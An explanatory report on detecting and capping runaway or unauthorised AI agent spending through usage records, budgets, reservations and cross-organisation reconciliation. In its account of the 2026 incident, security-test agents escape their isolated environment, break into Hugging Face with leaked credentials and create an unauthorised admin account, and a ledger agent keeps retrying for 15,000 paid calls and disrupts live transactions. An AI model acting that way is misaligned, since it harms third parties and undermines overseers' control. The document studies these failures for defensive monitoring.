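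No single organisation could have worked this out, because the contractor knew which numbers its equipment had dialled but not that the calls were break-in attempts. The sites that received the calls had records of failed logins but didn't know where they came from. The time of a call and the number dialled connected the two sets of records, much as a shared task number would connect the merchant's picture orders and machine rentals.

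The comparison depended on accurate clocks, but the clocks on the laboratory's computers were off by several minutes, and the one on the equipment that recorded its local network was off by several hours. To match a call billed at 14:05 with a login recorded at 13:58, an investigator would have to know that the log's clock was slow.

Few other organisations were checking their records. The intruder tried about 450 computers and got into more than 30, but only five sites contacted the laboratory about an attempted break-in. Identifying him took nearly a year. The trail led from California through Virginia and Bremen to another German city, where technicians needed him to stay connected for a long time to find his telephone line. Stoll's team therefore wrote fake documents about missile defence, and the intruder spent more than an hour reading them while the technicians finished the trace.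 West German authorities later arrested three men they suspected of selling passwords to the Soviet Union.

The 75-cent discrepancy therefore gave the laboratory a reason to investigate, and finding it took little extra effort because the program already checked the accounts every month. But the laboratory could not have traced the use to Germany from that discrepancy alone. It also needed records from a telephone company, a contractor, a university and two network operators, and people at each of them who were willing to help.

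### How OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they had the same incident

OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws when agents running on those models got out of the isolated test environment. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, the agents broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI intended this or knew about it at the time, and the two companies took several days to realise that they were investigating the same events.

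The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published after its investigation:

| Date | Who | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reports unusual network activity. Staff trace it to a security test and decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI | Staff investigate an internal server that has failed after heavy use by agents. They find an administrator account that nobody authorised, and take the server offline |
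| 7 July | OpenAI | Security tests resume |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | The company announces that an unknown party's AI agents have broken into its systems |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Staff contact Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | A monitoring tool reports unusual requests involving internal accounts. Staff begin stopping the tests |
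| 20 July | Both | The companies compare details and find that the two investigations overlap |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself within days, when a system that uses language models to sort security alerts connected several related signals. The company then ran AI agents over a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and reconstructed the sequence in hours. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) therefore described the intrusion in detail, but the company didn't know which model the attacker had used. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible.

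Hugging Face could not easily have identified the responsible party from its records, because the agents had used ordinary users' credentials that were already exposed on the Internet. An access record would have identified those users, just as a bill after LLMjacking identifies the victim. OpenAI's records had a similar weakness. Until early July, many of its test programs shared one credential for the server that later failed, so the credential alone could not show which agent had done what.

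On 20 July, OpenAI's staff were going through files from an account at an outside storage service, which the agents had used to keep material. The files contained Hugging Face credentials, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Three details then matched:

- Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, because its own investigation had shown that the attacker had them.
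- Hugging Face had come across the same account at the storage service.
- Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's internal server among the traces of the attack.

The matching credentials were weak evidence on their own. Some had been public, so two unrelated attackers could have obtained the same ones, and OpenAI says only that the match made a connection possible. The storage account was somewhat better evidence, though its password had also leaked. The server's name was the most informative because it belonged to OpenAI and led directly to the organisation running the agents. Coincidence was not a reasonable explanation for all three together.

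This was reconciliation in that two organisations compared records they had kept separately, but they matched exact identifiers in detailed logs rather than quantities. Neither company had to know how many tokens the agents had used or what they had cost. Monthly totals like those operators exchange under BCE would not have contained the identifiers. The nearest thing to a warning from resource use came on 4 July, when the server failed under the agents' heavy traffic. The failure led OpenAI's staff to the unauthorised account, but incident responders didn't yet understand that agents from separate tests had been using the server to exchange messages.

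The two companies had already been in contact on 17 July, three days before they made the connection. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, and neither side had a reason to compare server names. Neither company says when Hugging Face first found OpenAI's server name in its logs. If Hugging Face already had the name on 17 July and had mentioned it, OpenAI could have stopped the tests two days earlier, before its agents took over more of its own systems on 19 July.

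## Detecting and stopping runaway spending

OpenAI and Hugging Face took several days to discover that they were investigating the same incident. An agent that is spending money can do its damage in under an hour, so a usage record has to reach someone who can stop it quickly. The faster the agent spends, the sooner the record has to arrive. In four recent cases, the fastest agent spent more than 2,000 times as much per hour as the slowest.

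### From $21 to $50,000 an hour

The fastest of the four comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google Cloud's security consultants. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells it in detail. A global financial services company had assigned an agent to resolve discrepancies in its accounting ledger. The trouble began without any attack on the company, when the agent came across a corrupted empty value and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record instead of stopping or asking a person for help. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls and ran up about $50,000 in charges. It also had permission to write to the company's billing databases, and its attempts disrupted live transactions.

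In May 2026, the second agent rented too many servers while trying to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practise Internet routing. According to the blog post *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, its operator shut it down after 24 hours and received a bill of $6,531.30 from Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The operator said the agent had repeatedly deployed the same template, a file that lists the machines and services AWS should start. Each copy added its own hourly charges.

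The hobbyists knew about the agent long before the bill arrived. It had submitted a proposed change to their shared files, and they had discussed it in their chat channel. Some of them tried to mislead it and make it waste outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for, so they may have caused part of the bill. They could see the agent's activity but not its costs, and its operator evidently wasn't following either closely enough.

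Two other cases were slower. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until an invoice for $47,000 arrived. Fortune (2026) interviewed a chief executive whose agent had spent about $1,000 over a weekend.

The formula for losses to roaming fraud, the rate of spending multiplied by the sum of the reporting delay and the response time, works for these agents too. If somebody stops the agent the moment a record arrives, the losses are:

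| Case | Average rate | 5-minute delay | 4-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | $50,000 an hour | $4,200 | $200,000 | $1.2 million |
| Network scan | $272 an hour | $23 | $1,090 | $6,530 |
| Clarification loop | $178 an hour | $15 | $710 | $4,270 |
| Weekend agent | $21 an hour | $2 | $83 | $500 |

The larger figures for the ledger agent assume that nothing else, such as a credit limit or the provider's own limit on calls, would have stopped it. Even so, the four-hour rule that mobile operators adopted would have been far too slow in this case. In the other three cases, the rule would have limited the loss to about $1,000 or less, as long as somebody was watching.

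The system in the clarification loop had no spending limit or live cost monitoring, according to Ye and Tan. The model company's usage records were probably available within hours, so most of the eleven days was response time, and faster records alone would have saved little.

A company can also use the formula to calculate how much time it has to stop an agent. If it is willing to lose $1,000, it has about 3 hours and 40 minutes for the delay and the response together with the network scan, but only 72 seconds with the ledger agent. A person might have time to read an alert in 72 seconds, but a program would have to stop the agent.

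### Use appears in the records before its cost

Cloud companies often know what a customer has done long before they know what to charge for it. According to Wiggers's InfoQ article *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), AWS's activity log shows within minutes that somebody has started a machine or called a model, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later. With a day's delay, the network scan would have run up its entire bill before any of the cost appeared.

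Mobile operators face the same difference and exchange unpriced records to catch fraud sooner. An agent's operator could similarly set alerts for actions instead of expenses, such as starting more than ten machines in an hour or deploying the same template twice. Machines usually have a published hourly price, so a program can estimate their cost immediately. The cost of a model call is harder to predict because nobody knows how long the answer will be until the model finishes.

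Automatic responses have a delay too. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for a single day after attackers stole its access keys and used them to call Anthropic's model, Claude. AWS offers "budget actions", which can block an account's use of a service once spending reaches a set amount. But AWS compares spending with that amount only when it refreshes its budget data. A practitioner whom InfoQ cites calculated that an attacker could keep using the service for hours before the block took effect, long enough to run up the $14,000 bill.

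### Sixty-three overruns from public bug reports

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) examines how agents come to overspend, using 63 incidents that developers reported between 2023 and April 2026 on GitHub, a site for sharing code and discussing its faults. Khan started with projects for building agents that had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and kept those that offered a budget or token limit or had a report with a cost overrun in its title. He then searched 21 projects for words such as "budget", "runaway" and "infinite loop". Of 167 candidate reports, he kept 110: the 63 incidents, 28 cases in which a project's maintainers acknowledged a gap in its controls, 14 requests for new controls and 5 borderline cases.

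Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Reports | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loop | 27 | The agent repeats a step that keeps failing |
| Poor cost information | 22 | The developer can't see the cost, or sees a wrong figure |
| Growing context | 13 | The agent sends more and more text with its calls |
| Growing storage | 13 | Stored data adds to the cost |
| Missing budget | 12 | The software has no working limit on total spending |
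| Delegation | 11 | Several sub-agents spend at once without coordinating |
| Lost settings | 6 | The software drops settings meant for the model company |
| Images and other media | 6 | An image turns into a huge amount of text |

The 22 reports of poor cost information are directly relevant to whether records arrive in time, because a developer gains nothing from receiving a record sooner if the software shows no cost or the wrong one.

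A second person classified the reports independently, to test whether somebody else would reach the same result. The two raters used four labels: a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment on the problem, and a request for a feature. They agreed on 89.4% of their ratings, whereas chance alone would have produced about 35%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

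κ = (0.894 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.84

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so this is a good result. But it supports the figure of 63 only indirectly, because that figure comes from what Khan describes as a separate editorial grouping, not from the raters' labels. Kappa for the eight mechanisms was only 0.44. The raters identified poor cost information and media problems fairly reliably but often disagreed about the rest. The table is therefore a useful list of things that can go wrong, but it doesn't establish that retry loops are the most common.

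The catalogue also cannot show how common overruns are, as Khan stresses. He chose many of the projects because people had complained about costs there, and he searched them for complaints. He also found likely cases in 12 of 20 popular projects chosen without regard to costs. That makes it less likely that the problem is limited to the original 21 projects, though only one person classified the reports from this second sample. Neither sample includes the number of agent runs that stayed within budget, so the catalogue's 63 overruns cannot be converted into a rate.

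The largest loss Khan found is about $2,150, less than a twentieth of the ledger agent's. Companies don't usually report a $50,000 mistake on a public website, so the most expensive incidents are probably the most likely to be missing. Khan also found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before a user had paid for it, but people seldom file bug reports about overruns that cost them nothing.

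### Alerts, caps and reservations

Unlike a spending alert, which only sends a message, a spending cap stops further use. How well a cap works depends on when the program checks it. Suppose the seed merchant allows its agent $10 for model calls, and the agent has spent $9.80. The next call could cost up to 90 cents and will actually cost 50 cents.

| Control | What happens to the next call | Spending when the agent stops |
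|---|---|---|
| Alert at $8 | The message went out some time ago, and the agent makes this call and all later ones | No limit |
| Cap that counts each call afterwards | The agent has spent less than $10, so the program allows the call and refuses the one after it | $10.30 |
| Reservation before each call | $9.80 plus the possible $0.90 comes to more than $10, so the program refuses the call | $9.80 |

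With a *reservation*, the program sets aside the most that a call could cost before it sends the call, much as a hotel places a hold on a guest's credit card. Afterwards it deducts the real price and releases the rest. If *B* is the budget, *s* the amount spent, *h* the amount on hold for calls in progress and *e* the highest possible cost of the new call, the program allows the call only when:

*s* + *h* + *e* ≤ *B*

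If an agent makes its calls one at a time, a cap that counts each call's cost afterwards exceeds the budget by at most one call. If the merchant's agent sends fifty calls at once, all fifty start while the total is still $9.80, and spending reaches $34.80. A cap that relies on old billing data can exceed the budget by much more. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes an Australian consultant whose API key had become public in a forgotten project. Somebody used it to make more than 60,000 requests overnight. The bill was about $18,400, although the consultant had set a budget of about $7 and the account had a cap of $1,400.

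Khan compared the methods in a retry loop with a budget of 2 cents. Three widely used agent frameworks limited the number of steps or turns, and two other tools tracked spending but checked it only after each call. All five exceeded the budget in each of 30 runs. Khan's own software, which reserves the money before each call, never exceeded it. A step limit is an especially poor substitute for a spending limit because the cost of a step varies widely. In a related test, one step limit let spending reach nearly 14 times the budget.

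Reservations may also block work that the budget would have covered, because the program has to allow for the most expensive answer. Khan's standard estimate set aside four to six times what a call actually cost. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a budget of 5 cents, the software completed 22 tasks and refused 18, with almost a cent left over. It can estimate much more accurately by asking the model company to count the tokens in advance, but this adds a second or more to every call.

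The method also needs a reliable upper limit on cost, which may not exist for models that reason before answering. The customer can limit the length of the answer, but the model company may also charge for hidden reasoning tokens that this limit doesn't cover. For these models, Khan recommends using the company's controls on reasoning, with reservations as a backup.

Rented servers need a different kind of reservation because they keep costing money after the call that starts them. The merchant's four machines cost $12 an hour in total. A control program could reserve $12 for one hour at a time and shut the machines down when it can't reserve the next hour, since stopping only the agent would leave them running.

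A limit on the rate of spending can also help, because it reduces how much an agent can spend before the records arrive. Kelly, in a blog post for the software company Waxell, gives the example of Helicone, a tool that can limit a customer's spending on model calls over periods as short as a minute. With a limit of $5 a minute, the ledger agent's hour would have cost about $300 instead of $50,000. The same limit would never have affected the weekend agent, which spent about 35 cents a minute.

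### Three sub-agents and one budget

Agents often divide a job among *sub-agents*, agents that they start and direct. Suppose the merchant gives its agent a $100 spending limit, and the agent starts three sub-agents to survey different parts of the county. If the software copies the agent's settings to each sub-agent, each gets its own $100 limit, and together the three can spend $300 without any of them exceeding its limit. If each starts three more in the same way, the nine new sub-agents can spend another $900.

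The agent can prevent this by dividing the money, so that the sub-agents' budgets add up to no more than its own:

*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃ ≤ $100

Giving each of the three sub-agents $33 keeps the total within $100, but one with many damaged fields may run out while another has money to spare. Letting all three draw on one balance of $100 uses the money better, but the program has to handle simultaneous requests correctly. Otherwise the sub-agents can overspend, just as two people can overdraw a joint account holding $60 if both check the balance before either withdraws $50.

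Khan reproduced this mistake with three sub-agents that each made one model call. Each call cost 23 units (a unit is a thousandth of a cent), and the budget was 60. In the faulty version, each sub-agent checked the shared balance, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three checked before any had recorded a cost, so together they spent 69 units. The correct version used a *lock*, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and reserve money. It reserved 31 units per call, so only one call fitted into the budget.

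| Method | Budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance, lock and reservation | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in three | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget divided in three | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The experiment shows how the fault works, but not how often it happens in practice. Khan built the faulty version on purpose and chose settings that made the runs nearly identical, so 30 failures are hardly more informative than one. The same faulty program would have stayed within a budget of 69 units or more, so a developer who tests with a generous budget won't notice the fault.

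Two of the safe versions also did less work. A budget of 60 units was enough for two calls at their real price, but the version with a lock and reservation allowed one, and the version with a divided budget allowed none.

Khan's software goes further than a lock. He wrote it in Rust, a programming language whose compiler can enforce that a program uses a value only once. He treats a budget as such a value, so a program that copies it or spends it twice won't compile. The compiler rejected all three Rust translations of the faulty program. In a separate trial, four sub-agents working at the same time shared a budget of 5 cents and stayed within it, spending 4. The money went to whichever sub-agent requested it first, so they completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, and a runaway sub-agent could have used up the money the others needed.

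### Budgets as contracts

Ye and Tan propose writing limits like these into an *Agent Contract*, which states what an agent should deliver and what it may use. They define it as a list of seven parts:

*C* = (*I*, *O*, *S*, *R*, *T*, Φ, Ψ)

For the frost survey, the input *I* could be the county and the date of the frost, and the output *O* a list of damaged fields. The permitted skills *S* would include buying pictures and renting machines. The resource limits *R* might be five million tokens, 60 pictures, 20 machine-hours and $400, and the time limit *T* might be 12 hours. The success criteria Φ would require a result for every field. The termination conditions Ψ would end the work when a limit is reached, when the merchant cancels or when something fails beyond repair.

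Each resource has its own limit, in its own unit. The limit on pictures would therefore stop the agent from ordering all 60 again, even if it had plenty of tokens left. Ye and Tan require use to stay at or below the limit, but they also count a contract as violated as soon as use reaches it. If the second condition is applied literally, the merchant would have to set the limit at 61 pictures for an agent that needs 60.

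A monitoring program enforces the limits, so they don't depend on the agent's cooperation. Asking a model to be economical isn't enough. Ye and Tan cite earlier research in which models often exceeded tight token budgets. When an agent passes work to sub-agents, the contract also requires their budgets to fit within the agent's own.

In Ye and Tan's experiments, contracts reduced token use by 90% in a task with repeated rounds of work and made it far more predictable. No group of sub-agents exceeded the budget it had received. The size of the reduction depends as much on the task as on the contracts, since any limit that ends a loop early saves the tokens the rest of the loop would have used. Ye and Tan also compared eight agent frameworks and found that all of them could limit the number of steps and the running time, but none had an equivalent of an Agent Contract. This is unsurprising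 because Ye and Tan had just invented Agent Contracts, but it does show that the usual controls lack a rule for dividing budgets.

When Khan independently tested the Agent Contracts software, one of its main components failed with an internal error on every attempt, so he built the check from other parts of the package. In a later test with a budget of 2 cents, Agent Contracts, Khan's Rust software and an ordinary counter with a lock all stayed within budget. For a single agent, a four-line counter did as well as the Rust version. So the arithmetic of a hard cap is easy, but making sure that every paid call is checked against the cap is difficult.

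### Separate caps do not limit the total

The model company, the data company and the server company can each enforce a cap on their own service more reliably than the merchant can, because the agent has no way around the seller's own controls. But each cap covers only one seller. Suppose the merchant wants to spend at most $400 on the survey and sets caps with some room to spare:

$50 for the model + $400 for pictures + $100 for servers = $550

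The agent could spend $550 without exceeding its limit at any of the three. The merchant could lower the caps to $20, $310 and $70, which total $400. But then a survey that needed $5 of tokens, $300 of pictures and $80 of server time would stop at the server cap, even though its $385 total was within the budget.

A cap can also fail to cover one of the sellers an agent buys from. Kelly points out that most tools for controlling AI costs measure only calls to models. The network scan's cost was an AWS bill for infrastructure, so a cap on the agent's tokens would not have prevented most of it. In the $453 Codex case, the subscription had a limit, but the scripts spent the money through a separate API key.

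To limit the total, the suppliers would have to check one shared balance before they supplied anything. For the frost survey it might work like this:

1. The merchant opens a balance of $400 for the survey, and somebody whom all three suppliers trust keeps it.
2. The agent orders sixty pictures. The data company asks for a hold of $300, which leaves $100 available.
3. The server company asks for $12, for the first hour of four machines, and the model company asks for the highest possible cost of each call.
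4. Each supplier reports the real cost when it finishes, and the keeper of the balance releases the rest of the hold.
5. When the agent orders the pictures again, the data company asks for another $300. The balance is too low, so the company refuses the order.

The keeper has to process requests in order, or the suppliers will repeat the mistake of Khan's three sub-agents. Holds need an expiry time so that a supplier that crashes doesn't tie up the money indefinitely. All the suppliers have to use the same currency for their prices. A supplier that accepts orders without checking with the keeper, or a second API key that isn't linked to the balance, would again allow spending that the keeper doesn't control.

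An agent that makes four calls a second would have to wait for the keeper's answer each time. To avoid this, the keeper could give each supplier a small allowance, such as $5, and let it ask for more when that runs out. The total still couldn't exceed $400, but up to $5 might sit unused at each supplier. Khan outlines a system of this kind for one company's programs running on several computers, but has not built it. His working version keeps the balance inside a single program.

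A credit card limit already does part of this job, because the bank checks each payment against one total. It would stop the second picture order if the data company charged the card before delivering. It wouldn't work for a supplier that bills at the end of the month, because by then the agent has used the service and the merchant owes the money even if the charge would exceed the card's limit.

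## Telling abnormal use from ordinary heavy use

Anyone who sets a spending cap or tries to spot a runaway agent in its usage records needs some idea of what the work should cost, because a figure such as four million tokens means little without something to compare it with. Agents' use varies a great deal even when nothing is wrong, so if serious misbehaviour is also rare, most alarms will be false.

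### How much the cost of one task varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, gave coding agents 500 faults to fix in real software. Agents running on eight models each attempted every problem four times. For a given model and problem, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. In extreme cases, one run used 30 times as many as another.

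Small differences can grow because an agent sends the model the history of its work with every call. Suppose an agent opens the wrong file early on, which adds 10,000 tokens to this history, and then makes 50 more calls. The model will process the file again in each call, for a total of 500,000 tokens.

The expensive runs were no more likely to succeed than the moderately priced ones, and agents in them went back to view and edit the same files more often. Runaway agents also repeat themselves, so repetition alone doesn't distinguish them from ordinary heavy use.

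Knowing how hard a task is helps only a little in predicting how many tokens an agent will use. Software developers had estimated how long each fix would take a person, and the correlation between their estimates and the tokens used was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' forecasts of their own token use weren't much better, with a correlation of at most 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low.

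*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports a spread of 1.34 in the costs of repeated runs, which looks much smaller. Smékal ran a single model, Kimi K3, on five problems from the same collection, and repeated each identical task specification 15 times at each of three settings.

But this figure is a geometric standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically lie from the middle. If a run usually costs $1.00, about two-thirds of runs will cost between $0.75 and $1.34. Bai and colleagues compared the highest of four runs with the lowest, and in a bell-shaped distribution those two are about 2.06 standard deviations apart on average. Smékal's spread therefore implies a ratio of:

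1.34^2.06 ≈ 1.8

The two studies nearly agree about ordinary variation but differ about the extremes, since a 30-fold gap would practically never occur with Smékal's spread. The choice of tasks probably explains much of this difference. Kimi K3 solved four of Smékal's five problems at least 98% of the time, and Smékal also stopped any run that reached $4 or 120 steps. The other study's 500 problems included 100 that every model failed, and the models generally spent more on these than on those they could all solve.

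Deliberate changes to the settings or the task description also affect the cost. When Smékal raised the model's thinking effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the average cost of a run rose from 12 to 56 cents. Shortening the task description to a user story raised the cost by 30% on average, but by 115% on one problem. Anyone comparing two usage records should therefore know which model and settings each run used.

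### Ten unauthorised runs in a million

Suppose a model company handles a million agent runs, of which ten are unauthorised. Its detection program flags 99% of the unauthorised runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in a thousand is true. The calculation is also generous, because it assumes that nearly all unauthorised runs look unusual.

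A threshold for abnormal use can easily flag 1% of ordinary sessions by mistake. *TraceLab* (2026) analysed real sessions with coding agents and found an average of just over nine requests per session, but one session in a hundred had about 137 or more. A company that investigated every session with that many requests would investigate 10,000 in every million, even if nothing was wrong with any of them.

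When an event is rare, even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms, which is known as the *base-rate* problem. Axelsson applied it to computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a network that each day produces a million log entries and suffers two break-ins, which affect ten entries each. For two-thirds of its alarms to be true, even a program that caught every break-in could wrongly flag only about one innocent entry in 100,000. From studies of operators in power stations and factories, he also concluded that most people would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

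Telephone fraud is easier to detect, since about one call in 220 was fraudulent in the records that Sahin and Francillon studied. Runaway agents may also be more common than unauthorised ones, though nobody has published a reliable rate for either. If 1,000 of the million runs were runaways, the same program would produce 990 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so 9% of the alarms would be true.

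The company can avoid most of the false alarms by investigating only the runs that a second signal also flags, provided the second signal doesn't wrongly flag the same runs. The table compares some possibilities for the same million runs. It assumes that the second signal is a permission record, which flags nine of the ten unauthorised runs and one in 10,000 authorised runs.

| What raises the alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Share true |
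|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual use | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Unusual use and an independent signal of the same quality | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Unusual use and a signal that repeats half of its false alarms | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| Permission record | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Unusual use and permission record | 9 | 1 | 90% |

Token counts and dollar amounts would be a poor pair of measures for identifying abnormal use, because a large but legitimate job raises both. A permission record is more useful because it contains a different kind of information. In an experiment in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script and connected to the Internet in the same pattern, but used different remote services. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither. The paper's detector also checked which service each program used, and flagged only the agent. A company would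 still need its own policy to decide whether that agent was authorised.

Another approach is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative to acting on every signal. However, an agent that spends as fast as the ledger agent did can spend a lot during the wait.

### Five detection rules and a $1.3 million month

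In May 2026 Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent software OpenClaw, posted a bill for 30 days of OpenAI's services. It came to $1,305,088.81 for 603 billion tokens, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens*. His team of three was running about 100 coding agents, which reviewed proposed changes, looked for security flaws and wrote fixes. The use was deliberate, and OpenAI, which employs Steinberger, covered the cost.

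A good detection rule would not flag this month's spending, but it would flag one of the 100 agents if that agent behaved like the ledger agent and spent an extra $50,000 in an hour. The table shows how five rules would perform in both cases, using made-up settings. It assumes that the team spent evenly, at about $43,500 a day or $1,800 an hour, and that records arrive immediately.

| Rule | Alarm goes off when | The planned month | An extra $50,000 in an hour |
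|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The account spends $50,000 in a month | False alarm on the second day | No new alarm |
| Own history | A day costs three times the account's average | No alarm once the average has caught up | Missed, at 2.1 times the average |
| Peer group | Spending per person is ten times the average developer's | False alarm on the first day | No new alarm |
| Rate of increase | An hour costs five times the one before | False alarm if all the agents start together | Caught in about ten minutes |
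| Declared task budget | An agent spends more than the $2,000 a day declared for it | No alarm if every agent stays within its budget | Caught in under three minutes |

**Fixed thresholds** are simple, but there is no obvious place to set them. The research firm SemiAnalysis found company AI budgets ranging from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging Steinberger's month would have missed all four runaway agents in the previous section's cost comparison.

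Thresholds also go out of date. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's heaviest user was consuming about 100 billion tokens a month, up from about 100,000 a little over six years earlier. If that growth had been steady, use would have doubled about every four months.

**Comparing an agent with its own history** works well for customers with regular habits. Even a crude comparison would have revealed the sudden burst of requests from the Polish taxi company's account. If a customer normally spends $43,500 a day, a runaway agent can spend much more before it stands out. A new agent has no history to compare against, and Axelsson warns that an attacker can gradually train a detection system to accept his activity as normal.

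**Peer groups** give different answers depending on who is in the group. OpenAI estimates that its coding agent costs an average of $100 to $200 per developer per month. Steinberger's team spent about $435,000 per person, which is more than 2,000 times as much. But the team's 603 billion tokens come to 201 billion each, and that isn't exceptional among the heaviest users. Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, reports that Meta's top user consumed 281 billion tokens in 30 days and that one at OpenAI used 210 billion in a single week. (The OpenAI figure is hard to reconcile with Altman's 100 billion a month, and the two may count different things.)

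Some of this heavy use was also pointless. Meta's figures came from a leaderboard that gave employees titles such as "Token Legend", and some employees left agents working for hours to raise their scores. Fortune reported that Amazon employees ran trivial tasks for the same reason. A company that calculates normal use from records like these will count a good deal of waste as normal.

**The rate of increase** can reveal sudden trouble, but many legitimate jobs also start suddenly. The clarification loop cost an average of $178 an hour, so a rule based on the rate of increase might not have flagged it after the first hour. Counting tokens rather than spending would avoid one kind of false alarm. Steinberger was paying extra for a faster mode, and said that turning it off would have cut the bill to about $300,000. A customer who switched it on could see spending rise more than fourfold while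 the agents did the same work.

**A declared task budget** differs from the other four because it shows what the responsible party intended. But it has to be detailed enough to reveal abnormal use. If Steinberger's team had declared only a $1.5 million total for the month, an extra $50,000 would have fitted within it. The rule in the table also needs records that identify each agent. There may have been no budget to check that month, since Steinberger wanted to see how his team would develop software if cost didn't matter.

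A trial run makes it easier to set a sensible budget. In Smékal's experiments, cost predictions for an unfamiliar task based only on other tasks were typically off by 161%. One trial run, costing 11 cents, reduced the typical error to 36%. The budget still had to be 1.9 times the prediction to cover the real average cost for 90% of the combinations of wording and thinking effort.

A program can also revise its forecast after each call while the agent works. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, did this with a statistical model trained on earlier runs. It gives a range that should contain the final token total 90% of the time. The range did so in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the models' own forecasts. The researchers then replayed 288 recorded runs and used the forecasts to decide when to stop them. This used 21% fewer tokens than a fixed budget that let the same number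 of runs reach their recorded end. They did not test whether those runs had solved their tasks.

Such forecasts are better suited to controlling budgets than to finding rare misconduct. With 9% of totals falling outside the range, an alarm for each one would produce about 90,000 false alarms in a million ordinary runs. Budgets also can't be used to detect a thief who stays within them, and someone has to check that the software enforces them. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which describes a system for limiting agents' spending, reports that the system's software wasn't enforcing a limit, although everything an operator could inspect looked correct.

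### What records from several organisations would add

Combined records would show that the agent in the frost survey had done the whole job five times. They could also reveal an agent that spreads its spending to stay below every supplier's threshold. However, the suppliers' signals would not be fully independent, since a legitimate national survey would also need more pictures, machines and tokens.

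Nobody appears to have measured how much combined usage records would help detect misbehaving agents. The closest work on AI is *Magnet* (2026), which looks for people who split a harmful project across several conversations, such as by asking for a login form in one and code for sending emails in another. It links one user's conversations by their content, whereas usage records would link the use of several companies' services by the amounts used. In *RSIGym* (2026), a monitoring agent that tracked all the services in an experiment detected unauthorised model calls worth six cents, but a single research team controlled those services.

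Banks offer a better comparison, because criminals move money through accounts at several of them. *Project Hertha*, a joint study by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, tested whether a payment system could help banks find such accounts. It used artificial records of 308 million transactions by 1.8 million accounts at eight banks, with 2,000 money-laundering schemes added. Each bank had detailed information about its own customers. The payment system had only the time, amount, purpose and coded account numbers of transactions between banks, which makes its data similar to usage records.

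The programs flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts and found these shares of the illicit ones:

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks with the payment system's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

Cooperation therefore helped most with schemes that were new to the programs, and it was also particularly useful for complicated schemes involving many accounts at different banks. But these programs had been trained on confirmed cases. When the researchers had a program look for anomalies in the payment system's data without such examples, it found only 6% of the illicit accounts, and 92% to 95% of its alarms were false. Companies that pooled agents' usage records would probably start in a similar position, because they have no shared collection of confirmed cases.

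In an earlier simulation, BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2025), new methods using combined data found up to three times as much complex money laundering as the existing rules that banks apply separately, with up to 80% fewer false alarms. Some of the improvement may have come from the methods rather than the data. Hertha is a cleaner test of sharing because it used equivalent programs with and without the payment system's help.

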